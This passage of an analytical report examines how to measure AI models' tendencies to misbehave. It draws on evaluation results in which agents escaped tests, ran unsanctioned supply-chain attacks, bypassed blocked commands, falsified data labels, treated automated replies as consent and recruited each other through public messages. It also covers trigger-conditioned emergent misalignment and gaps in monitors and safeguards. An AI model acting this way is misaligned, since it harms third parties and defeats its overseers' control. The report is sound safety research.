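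These figures are useful for different purposes. A company running one long task needs a rate per run to estimate the chance that something will go wrong. A security team that has to investigate each unsanctioned action needs to know how many to expect. A count of models that misbehaved at least once is the least useful, since any model with a nonzero probability of misbehaving will eventually do so if evaluators run it often enough.

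Some narrower classes would tell us more, but AISI's summary doesn't give the numbers for them. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the permitted area. We can't compare those runs with the correctly configured ones because AISI doesn't give the size of either group. AISI reports that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. That omission may have mattered a great deal, since Astra's attacks in the later simulations fell from 12.0% to 0.4% when AISI spelled out the limits.

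Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also doesn't give the number of runs for the later simulations. It reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. The rates for Astra and Sol could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or from 140 and 30 in 480 runs each.

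| If there were | Range for Astra's 29.2% | Range for Sol's 6.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 runs of each model | 18% to 43% | 2% to 17% |
| 480 runs of each model | 25% to 33% | 4% to 9% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which assume the runs are independent. With 48 runs, the zero for GPT-5.5 would mean very little. A model that attacks in 6% of runs, about as often as Sol did, has a 5% chance of never attacking in 48 runs.

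Astra attacked in 29.2% of these runs, which is also more than twice the 12.0% that OpenAI reported from AISI's tests of the same model. The two figures appeared within a month of each other, and neither account explains the difference. AISI may have used different scenarios or reasoning settings, or counted different things.

Evaluators also have to decide which attacks count as unapproved. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Excusing attacks that followed such a reply would therefore lower Astra's rate but not the other two. That would be too generous, since an agent that recognises an automatic reply shouldn't treat it as consent. But this is a judgement about conduct,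 which a larger sample wouldn't settle.

### Agents that influence each other

In AISI's incident, earlier runs affected later ones, so unlike coin tosses, the runs didn't each give us fresh information. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

The evidence that Mythos 5 was more inclined to misbehave than Sol may be weaker than it looks. Nine of the 10 bad runs were Mythos 5's. If the bad runs had been scattered at random among the two models' 78 runs, there would be only about a 2% chance that Sol had one or none of them. But this calculation treats Mythos 5's nine bad runs as independent, and AISI says that the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If that agent's messages led some of the others to misbehave,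 we have fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence, and we can't say how many without knowing which runs it influenced.

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) took part in the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages. If they had been independent, the standard error would be only 1.4 percentage points, but it would still be unclear what the 58% was an estimate of.

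Statisticians correct for dependence by working out an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the dependent ones. For a single group of n agents, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how strongly any two agents' behaviour is correlated. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all do the same thing. With 1,200 agents and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 10, and the standard error rises to 16 points. We don't know what ρ was here, and one incident can't tell us. We would need to see how much the share of agents that join in varies from one such group to another.

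It is also unclear what quantity the 58% would estimate. Suppose that an agent working alone starts an attack once in 1,000 runs, but that 58% of agents join an attack if another agent has started one and told them about it. The following table compares the results of running this same model alone and in groups of 1,200 agents.

| | Agents working alone | Groups of 1,200 in contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
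| Chance that somebody starts an attack | 0.1% per agent | 70% per group |
| Share of agents that attack if somebody does | | 58% |
| Average misbehaviour rate per agent | 0.1% | 41% |

With the same weights and task, the average attack rate is 41% in groups, about 400 times higher than when agents are tested alone. No group has a rate of 41%, because in about 30% of groups no agent attacks, and in the rest more than half do. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would see almost no attacks, because her test would contain no messages from other agents.

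After the incident, OpenAI tested how its models respond to such messages. It gave an agent a browsing task with a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed none of them. The test suggests that a group of Astra agents would be harder to recruit than a group of Sol agents, at least with messages like these. However, OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, and the test didn't measure how agents communicate when working for the same user.

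### Do models or contexts vary more?

OpenAI, AISI and Apollo Research have run Sol and Astra on enough of the same tests to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the context. The next table includes three tests that this report has not yet described. In the first, an agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and misbehaves if it looks for a way around it. In the second, another model has just blocked one of the agent's commands, and the agent misbehaves if it tries the same thing again or bypasses the block. In the third, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a shortcut in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack.

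| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working round a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking the planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper messages from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Misaligned outcomes in office work, without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Retrying or bypassing a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
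| Serious misbehaviour in employees' coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's highest rate is more than 470 times its lowest, and Astra's highest is more than 460 times its lowest rate above zero. The two models usually differ by much less within a single test. When both rates are above zero, one is two to six times the other, except in the data labels test, where Sol's rate is about 200 times Astra's. So in these tests, context is usually a better predictor of how often a model will misbehave than which of the two models it is.

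We should be careful about generalising from that. The rows differ in what counts as misbehaviour as well as in context, and we would expect working round an error message to be more common than a serious security breach. Evaluators also chose the rows. Most are difficult situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and one is a sample of ordinary work. If we kept only the difficult situations, the rates would vary less across contexts, and if we compared Astra with a model trained to do harm, they would vary more across models. Whether rates vary more across contexts or across models therefore depends on which contexts and models we include.

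The rankings change less than the rates. Astra has the lower rate in seven of the eight rows. It also had the lowest rate of the four models that OpenAI tested on office work, both with and without the approval policy. But the order of the other three changed. GPT-5.6 Luna misbehaved slightly more often than Sol without the policy (19.7% against 18.8%) and slightly less often with it (7.2% against 8.0%). OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs with these figures, so the change may be due to chance. In Hoscilowicz's experiment, the larger instruction-trained Qwen3 endorsed more of the bad strategies than the smaller one when the prompt encouraged them (58 replies to 51) and fewer when it discouraged them (2 to 3). Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

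Chance is a less likely explanation for the supply-chain attacks. Even if AISI ran each model only 48 times, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol would be an unusual result for two models with the same tendency. In the other test, however, Sol attacked the planted shortcut in more than half of its runs and Astra never did. Both tests involved hard cybersecurity problems, with the usual safeguards off and a forbidden target within reach. An evaluator who had seen only the shortcut test would probably have predicted that Astra would also do better in AISI's test.

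The way companies build tests may contribute to this. OpenAI designed the shortcut test after the Hugging Face incident, in which difficult problems from the same benchmark played a central part. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on situations made to resemble this test, but it did train the model not to cheat or take unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI based its test on cases in which models attacked real software projects through social engineering and malicious contributions. A new model may have improved most on the kinds of misbehaviour its developer already knew about. If so, it will outperform its predecessor more consistently on tests for those kinds than on tests for other kinds.

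The order was different in older tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models broke the rules of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The rates for GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) were close, so it would have been hard to predict from them that GPT-5.5 would make no attacks in the later simulations. Anthropic's two models had the lowest rates, but a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, took most of the unsanctioned actions in the incident at AISI. Mythos 5 wasn't in the earlier test, so this doesn't show that a ranking changed, but it is a reason not to rank companies by such results.

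Even within one set of runs, which model misbehaves more can depend on the kind of misbehaviour. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received fewer flags than Sol for deception, for hiding uncertainty and for misbehaviour overall, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. The glass that broke in every drop that would break glass A was at least as fragile as A however we weighted the heights. Astra would be less inclined to misbehave than Sol in that strong sense only if its rate were no higher than Sol's for every kind of misbehaviour in every context, but its rate was higher in AISI's simulations and in OpenAI's count of credential searches.

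## Can a tendency be measured as a property of the model?

If a model's misbehaviour rate varies this much with context, no single rate can describe the model. Voudouris and colleagues think evaluators should instead measure how the probability of a behaviour changes with context, and treat that relationship as the property of the model.

### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues write the relationship as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π represents the features of the context that affect it, and θ represents whatever in the system determines its response to those features. If we hold the system fixed and vary π, we get the system's response function, described in terms of the features we chose to vary.

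The same formula covers capabilities and tendencies. A capability varies with the *demands* of a task. For example, we can measure a model's ability to add by how its share of correct answers falls as the numbers get longer. A tendency varies with *incentives*, which make a behaviour more or less attractive without making it harder or easier. A model might be more likely to give forbidden advice when the user's need sounds urgent, and less likely when the prompt mentions that somebody will review the conversation.

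One way to avoid choosing weights is to compare thresholds. Glass A's average rate of breaking depends on how much each height counts, but the glass starts to break at one metre whatever the weights. Voudouris and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems in this way. A model might usually misbehave above a certain level of incentive, and that level could be the same in two companies where its misbehaviour rates are very different. But some response functions, such as glass B's, have no threshold.

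Incentives also may not be the right thing to vary. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools far more often when they had harmless-sounding names, though a name doesn't make a tool easier to use or more rewarding. In AISI's study of 12 features, it made little difference whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there may be better ways to divide up the context, and that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter. They regard finding such a theory as the main scientific task.

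### From test scores to measurements

Without such a theory, they argue, a test score doesn't measure a disposition. Imagine someone who has never heard of thermometers and wants to know how hot a cup of tea is. She collects eight indicators, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some marked glass tubes of unknown liquid, and dips them all in the tea. Five of the eight react (the chocolate melts, a hand jerks away or a liquid rises past its mark), so she reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give the same tea a different score.

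The tea score is still somewhat informative, because someone who always uses the same eight indicators can tell a hot cup from a cool one. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated conversations were usually fairly close, even without a theory of why its models misbehave. Problems arise when someone compares scores from different indicators or applies a score to conditions unlike those of the test.

Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps for measuring a disposition properly:

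1. Define the subject, meaning the exact system that has the disposition.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour.
3. Put those features on a scale, without using the system's own results to do it.
4. Vary the features systematically, and estimate the probability of the behaviour at each setting.

The third step prevents a circular argument. If we call an incentive strong because the model misbehaved under it, we learn nothing from finding that the model misbehaves under strong incentives.

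The first step is to define "the model," which can mean the weights alone, the weights with a company's standing instructions, or a whole product with filters and search tools. A filter that blocks dangerous replies makes the product safer without changing the weights, just as a protective box keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making the glass stronger. Whether the filter counts as context therefore depends on whether the weights or the product are being measured. AISI removed some of this protection when it tested GPT-6 Astra with its usual classifiers switched off.

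Voudouris and colleagues think no choice of subject for an evaluation is correct for every purpose, and that evaluators should state which one they have made. They want every evaluation to focus on the system people use, but say that safety tests may need to examine the underlying model more thoroughly, since the rest of the system may fail to prevent misbehaviour, just as a box may fail to protect a glass from a hard shake. Sometimes the subject includes people. When evaluators test whether a model helps a team hack a computer system, the result may depend more on the team than on the model.

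They also hope to use measured curves to predict behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, as engineers estimate the load that would break a material from its behaviour under lighter loads. Engineers can do this because they know a good deal about how materials fail. Someone who dropped glass A only from below a metre would never see it break, and she couldn't tell from her results whether a higher drop would break it.

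### Scores that depend on other models

Some evaluators already use a more sophisticated method than averaging, called *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for testing people. Its simplest version gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

Software estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability from a table showing which systems answered which questions correctly. A question counts as difficult because many systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it correctly answered questions that others failed.

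Voudouris and colleagues object that each system's score then depends on which other systems took the test. Suppose three models have ability scores of −1, 0 and 1, where 0 is the group's average. If two much stronger models join, at 3 and 4 on the same scale, the average rises to 1.4. When we reset that average to 0, the model that scored 0 now scores −1.4, although its weights haven't changed. This is a reference class problem, with the tested models as the reference class. A deceptiveness score would behave the same way, so a model could score as unusually honest in one group and unusually deceptive in another.

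The change is harmless in this example because the difficulty of every question also falls by 1.4. The gaps between the models and each model's predicted chance of answering each question correctly stay the same. The objection is more serious when systems have different strengths. If most of the original systems were bad at arithmetic, the arithmetic questions count as hard and the legal ones as easy. If many of the added systems are good at arithmetic and bad at law, that order can reverse, and the predictions for the original systems will change too. Voudouris and colleagues accept the method where a theory fixes the difficulty of the questions in advance, as psychologists' theories do for some memory tests.

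### Too much or too little of a tendency

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) applies a version of this approach to tendencies. In the formula above, more ability always raises the chance of a correct answer, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15 compared with $10 and $5. A model that is too cautious would take the $10, and one that is too willing to take risks would try for the $500.

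They therefore give each question an *ideal band*, the range of a tendency within which a model will probably choose the best answer. For this question the band runs from −3 to 1, on a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk and positive ones mean avoiding it. If b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band, and θ is now the model's position on the scale, then:

P(best answer) = A × S(a(θ − b₁)) × S(a(b₂ − θ)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

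S(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, so the first S is small when θ is far below the band, and the second is small when θ is far above it. The number a controls how steep the sides of the curve are, and A makes its highest point exactly 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a larger for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at each limit close to 50%. With their basic steepness set to 1, the formula gives these results for the question about money:

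| Model's θ for avoiding risk | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 4% |

To estimate θ, they give a model many questions with different bands and find the value that makes its answers most probable. Suppose a model fails this question but chooses the best answer to another, whose band runs from −1 to 3. The probability of both results is 9% if θ is 0, 46% if it is 1, 74% if it is 2 and 52% if it is 3. From these two answers alone, we would put θ at about 2.

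The calculation uses no other model's answers, so the estimate doesn't change when new models take the test. The estimate does depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-4.1, which set the bands by comparing each question with a written description of each level.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies: preferring red things to blue ones, avoiding risk, seeking company, and *ultracrepidarianism* (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They tested each with about 350 multiple-choice questions, kept easy so that wrong answers would reflect a model's preferences rather than inability. They tested ten open models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1), along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered first with no special instructions, then with seven different instructions asking for levels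 of the tendency from −3 to 3.

The measured θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level requested in the instructions in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Seeking company was the main exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects a tendency when one is present, but the instructions were so direct that the models may only have been obeying them. At level 2 for avoiding risk, for example, the prompt told the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as being worth more than twice as much.

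Changing the instructions also changed θ more than changing the model did. GPT-4o's θ for colour ranged from −2.83 to 2.85 depending on its instructions, while the twelve models' values without instructions lay between −0.76 and 1.28. So θ describes a model together with its prompt. The models still differed without instructions, sometimes by a lot. On risk, Llama 3.2 had a θ of −2.79, which is strongly risk-seeking, while one of the DeepSeek models had 1.10.

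### Predicting answers to new questions

A measured tendency is more useful if it helps predict what a model will do elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took 360 questions, each with a passage of text, from two existing collections. For half the questions, the passage didn't contain the answer, and the model was supposed to say so. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, using GPT-4.1's ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. In some versions, they also included GPT-4.1's ratings for tendencies.

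The program's score is how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the models.

| Level of ultracrepidarianism the prompt asked for | Ability ratings only | With ratings for ultracrepidarianism | With ratings for all four tendencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
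| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

They repeated the comparison with six existing tests that were not designed around these tendencies, including questions from the American SAT and LSAT exams. When the program had already trained on questions from all six, the extra ratings raised its score by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Predicting results on a test it had never seen is harder and more useful. There, the ratings raised its score by 0.019, which is still a small gain, and improved the predictions for ten of the twelve models.

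According to the paper's summary, tendencies measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. But the paper describes the program's inputs as ratings of the questions, with no model's θ among them. The results therefore show that knowing which questions are likely to make a model overreach helps predict its behaviour, but not that a θ measured on one set of questions stays the same on another. We would need to know that to treat θ as a constant property of the model.

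An overlapping team has since extended the method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which contains 8,376 questions covering 28 tendencies. Some of these tendencies, such as need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, are closer to serious misbehaviour. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a target band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned the question a band without seeing the target. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of all questions, but for only 6.2% of those on psychopathy. The lower and upper limits each differed by at most one level for 83.2% of all questions.

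Romero and colleagues say these figures show only how consistent their materials are, because nobody knows the right bands. They don't estimate θ for any model. Two language models could also agree because they make the same mistakes. Even a good multiple-choice question about psychopathy is very different from a situation in which an agent has the tools to break into another company's systems.

The ideal band also matters less for the worst kinds of misbehaviour. For blackmail it has no lower limit, because a model can't be too reluctant to blackmail people in the way it can be too cautious about money. The two-sided curve therefore becomes one-sided, and we want to know how much pressure it takes to make the model blackmail someone.

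### Traits in people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human personality. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel questioned whether broad traits such as honesty explained much of what people do. He pointed out that people's behaviour in one kind of situation correlated only weakly with their behaviour in another, seldom above about 0.3. A child who cheats in a test may be only slightly more likely than other children to steal.

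Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite Mischel, with two later papers, for the narrower point that too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. The later papers are more useful here because they offer an alternative to a constant trait. In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable *if-then profiles*. One boy may hit back if other children tease him but stay calm if an adult scolds him, while another boy does the opposite. The two boys could be equally aggressive on average, and someone who knew only the average couldn't predict which of them would hit back when teased. Mischel and Shoda thought that these patterns, which are in effect simple response functions, were part of personality.

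William Fleeson defended broad traits in a different way in 2001. He asked people to report several times a day how they were behaving, and found that most were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. But each person's average hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of behaviour, with a stable centre and a wide spread.

If-then profiles seem to suit language models better than Fleeson's distributions do. A person's average behaviour is stable partly because most weeks contain a similar mix of work, family and friends. A model can serve a bank, a school and a team of hackers at the same time, and its average behaviour will differ for each, so its overall distribution depends on its users as well as its weights.

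### A common cause of misbehaviour

A broad tendency to misbehave would be easier to believe in if a single cause inside a model produced misbehaviour in many contexts. The best evidence for such a cause comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which users asked for code and an assistant gave them insecure code without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

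One explanation is that the training strengthened a single pattern inside the model. A model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers, and researchers look for a *direction*, a way of changing those numbers that goes with a certain behaviour. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that traced emergent misalignment to a single direction, and other work that found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaviour less common. These interventions are good evidence that the feature is a cause of the misbehaviour.

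Such a feature works somewhat like a dial. If training on insecure code turned one dial up everywhere, it would be reasonable to say that the model had acquired a general tendency to misbehave. But the dial would need to have much the same setting in every context.

A single overall tendency to misbehave also doesn't seem to explain which kinds of misbehaviour a model shows. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They used 3,202 questions to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and excluded questions on the subject of the training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in the kinds they showed. Each model was trained on each dataset only once, so some of the differences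 may be due to chance. Still, Domingues and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which training on insecure code led to more attempts to seek control, and training on bad advice led to more directly harmful recommendations. They consider it an open question why narrow training affects behaviour so widely.

The spread can also depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, but never when he said he was bored on a road trip.

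In other experiments the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python code, or a note that the request was for teaching materials.

| Further training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversation | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
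| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers much more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the cue, but this was still about ten times its rate without the cue.

Some cues had nothing to do with incentives. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data that had previously led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler when a question came in a special format. They tried to prevent this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" throughout the training. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without an added instruction, but they did so nearly every time when given the one from training. Some also did so often when told "Never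 adopt any unexpected characters". The wording seems to have mattered more than the meaning, and an evaluator who varied only incentives would have had no reason to test these instructions.

Misbehaviour can spread even without changing the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that are given harmful examples in the prompt and then asked unrelated questions. It finds that the spread of misbehaviour to those answers depends on whether the prompt presents the examples as something to continue.

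These results are compatible with the fishing model having a single internal cause for many kinds of misbehaviour, which a mention of the sea strengthens. But the strength of that cause would then depend on the context, so finding it wouldn't give us a constant tendency. Researchers built these models to show the effect, and models that companies train in the ordinary way may change their behaviour less abruptly. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that any bad examples in a company's training data would also be mixed with a much larger number of good ones.

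### The response function and its contexts

We can still say that the fishing model's response function belongs to it, because the function includes both the 0% for road trips and the 8.7% for fishing trips. Like glass A's graph, the function is intrinsic to the model and stays the same even when a change in context changes the probability of misbehaving.

This seems true of every model, including one whose behaviour follows no pattern, so the claim is useful only if we can describe the function briefly and use the description to predict new cases. We can do this for radium with a single number. A threshold or a θ would do the same for a language model if it predicted behaviour across many contexts, but the evidence so far is a small improvement in predicting exam answers.

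Another objection is that somebody still has to choose the contexts. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on how we measure it and on what scale, and the same could be said of a tendency. This objection can be partly answered. GPT-2 Small's design determines which inputs are possible. It can take in at most 1,024 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs of full length. Changing the scale also doesn't change the function. If we record the speed at which a glass lands instead of the height of the drop, the graph looks different, but the same drops break the glass.

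We have to choose a reference class again as soon as we want to say anything about the function. Nobody can test 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so an evaluator has to pick a few and assume that the model will behave similarly on others. She also has to weight the contexts if she wants to report one number, even a proportion of cases like Manley and Wasserman's. Some features that matter, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, may be outside her control.

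Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing trips because they had put the poisonous recipes in the training data themselves. An outside evaluator who had never seen that data could have followed all four of Voudouris's steps, varied urgency, oversight and the user's motives, and found a rate of zero every time.

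## Which probability should a decision about a model use?

A company with a new model has to decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. Hájek conceded that his proposal doesn't settle which condition to use for such a decision. Model A misbehaves less often than model B in ordinary tasks (0.01% against 0.1%) but more often in tasks with a goal conflict (20% against 5%). Even a company that knew these four figures exactly wouldn't know which model to choose if it could release only one.

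### Letting the decision fix the class

A company that releases a model is in a position like that of Smith's insurer. It is responsible for all the runs its customers will make, so those runs are the natural reference class. If customers make a million runs a month and 0.1% of them involve a goal conflict, A will misbehave about 300 times a month and B about 1,050 times. The company should then prefer A, and it can make that choice without a probability for any particular run.

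Software engineers have worked this way for decades. John Musa of Bell Laboratories explained the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An *operational profile* is a list of the operations users perform, with the probability of each. Engineers test the operations in those proportions, so the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use. A conventional program usually does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often users trigger its faults. Engineers therefore don't expect a program to have the same failure rate for all users.

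Even with the right profile, testing reveals little about very rare failures, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and we began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then T / (T + t), so it has only an even chance of running another T hours without failing. Designers of flight-control software have aimed for less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To be 95% confident that a language model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 independent runs with no misbehaviour.

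This assumes that use stays the same. If the share of tasks with a goal conflict rises from 0.1% to 5%, A will misbehave about 10,000 times a month instead of 300. The release could cause such a rise, because customers whose tasks conflict with rules may learn that A finishes them and B doesn't, just as consumptive Englishmen would learn which insurance rate was cheaper.

The profile hardly matters when an attacker chooses the inputs. If he can create a goal conflict whenever he likes, he has an 89% chance of making A misbehave at least once in ten attempts, compared with 40% for B. The company that chose A for its low rate in ordinary use has released the model that is easier to exploit. More careful records of past use wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because attackers adapt to whatever the company releases.

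### Giving a range

A company that can't predict how people will use a model could calculate the model's misbehaviour rate for every plausible share of tasks with goal conflicts. If that share is between 0.1% and 5%, A's rate is between about 0.03% and 1.0%, and B's is between about 0.10% and 0.35%. These ranges overlap, so the company can't tell from them which model would misbehave less, but it can still use them to make some decisions. If it accepts a rate of up to 0.5%, it could release B at any share in this range, but could release A only if it expected goal conflicts in less than about 2.4% of tasks.

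Comparing the ranges can also hide a clear ranking. If goal conflicts make up between 1% and 5% of tasks, A's range is 0.21% to 1.0% and B's is 0.15% to 0.35%. The ranges overlap, but B misbehaves less often than A at every share of conflicts from 1% to 5%. The company should therefore compare the models at each share before comparing their ranges.

Harm matters as well as frequency. Suppose that misbehaviour during a goal conflict does ten times as much damage as misbehaviour in an ordinary task. If q is the share of tasks with a conflict, the two models do equal damage when 1.5q = 0.0009(1 − q), which gives a q of about 0.06%. B does less damage at every share from 0.1% to 5%, so a company that wants to limit damage can choose B, even though the misbehaviour rates alone didn't settle the choice.

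Somebody still has to decide which shares are plausible. If we allow everything from no conflicts to nothing but conflicts, A's range is 0.01% to 20% and B's is 0.1% to 5%, and both are too wide to be much use. Kyburg's rules had a similar problem with Smith's artificial classes. A range also treats its extremes and the values in between alike, so a company with good reason to think conflicts will be rare can't use that knowledge unless it assigns probabilities to the shares.

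### Using the worst context found

A more cautious company could judge each model by its highest misbehaviour rate in any context tested. It would then choose B, whose highest rate is 5%, over A, whose highest is 20%. This is sensible if attackers will choose the inputs, or if a single failure would be intolerable.

But the highest rate found depends on the search, and an evaluator who tried only ordinary tasks would choose A. A company that searches harder than its rivals will tend to find worse behaviour, so the rule penalises careful testing. To compare two models fairly, evaluators have to use the same search method and number of attempts on both.

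A search can miss incidents even in runs that have already happened, and it is much harder to search contexts that nobody has yet created. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and reported three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August 2026 while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

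We also learn little from the worst case about how often a model will misbehave. Voudouris and colleagues object that testers trying to provoke misbehaviour sample only a tiny part of the possible contexts, chosen because they expect trouble there. Such tests can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only under contrived provocation from one that does so reliably in many situations. If a company refused to release any model that someone could provoke, it would probably never release one. The company also needs to consider what would prevent the misbehaviour from doing harm.

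### Arguing from causes and safeguards

Engineers in dangerous industries often argue for a system's safety without relying on its overall failure rate. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a *safety case* from operators of offshore platforms. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

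Anthropic made a similar argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It used the model heavily for coding and data generation, but didn't believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It also relied on monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's alignment. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

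This kind of argument can support lower probabilities than direct testing can. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one run in 10,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. Successful sabotage should occur in one run in a million. Evaluators would need about three million runs without successful sabotage to establish that rate directly, but far fewer runs to test the model and the monitor separately.

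We can multiply the two figures only if the monitor works equally well wherever the model attempts sabotage. If half the attempts occur in runs with the monitor off, the rate is about one in 20,000, or 50 times higher. Similar gaps occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the three incidents Anthropic first reported, the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a contractor's test environment had a configuration error. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 also had no cyber safeguards, and the testers had given it internet access on purpose. An argument that assumed working safeguards would not have covered these runs.

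To make a good safety case, a company therefore has to know which contexts lead its model to misbehave and whether its safeguards work in them. Without a mature theory of those contexts, it can still argue from the mechanisms it understands, but its conclusion depends on how complete and accurate its list of contexts is.

### A model with no record of its own

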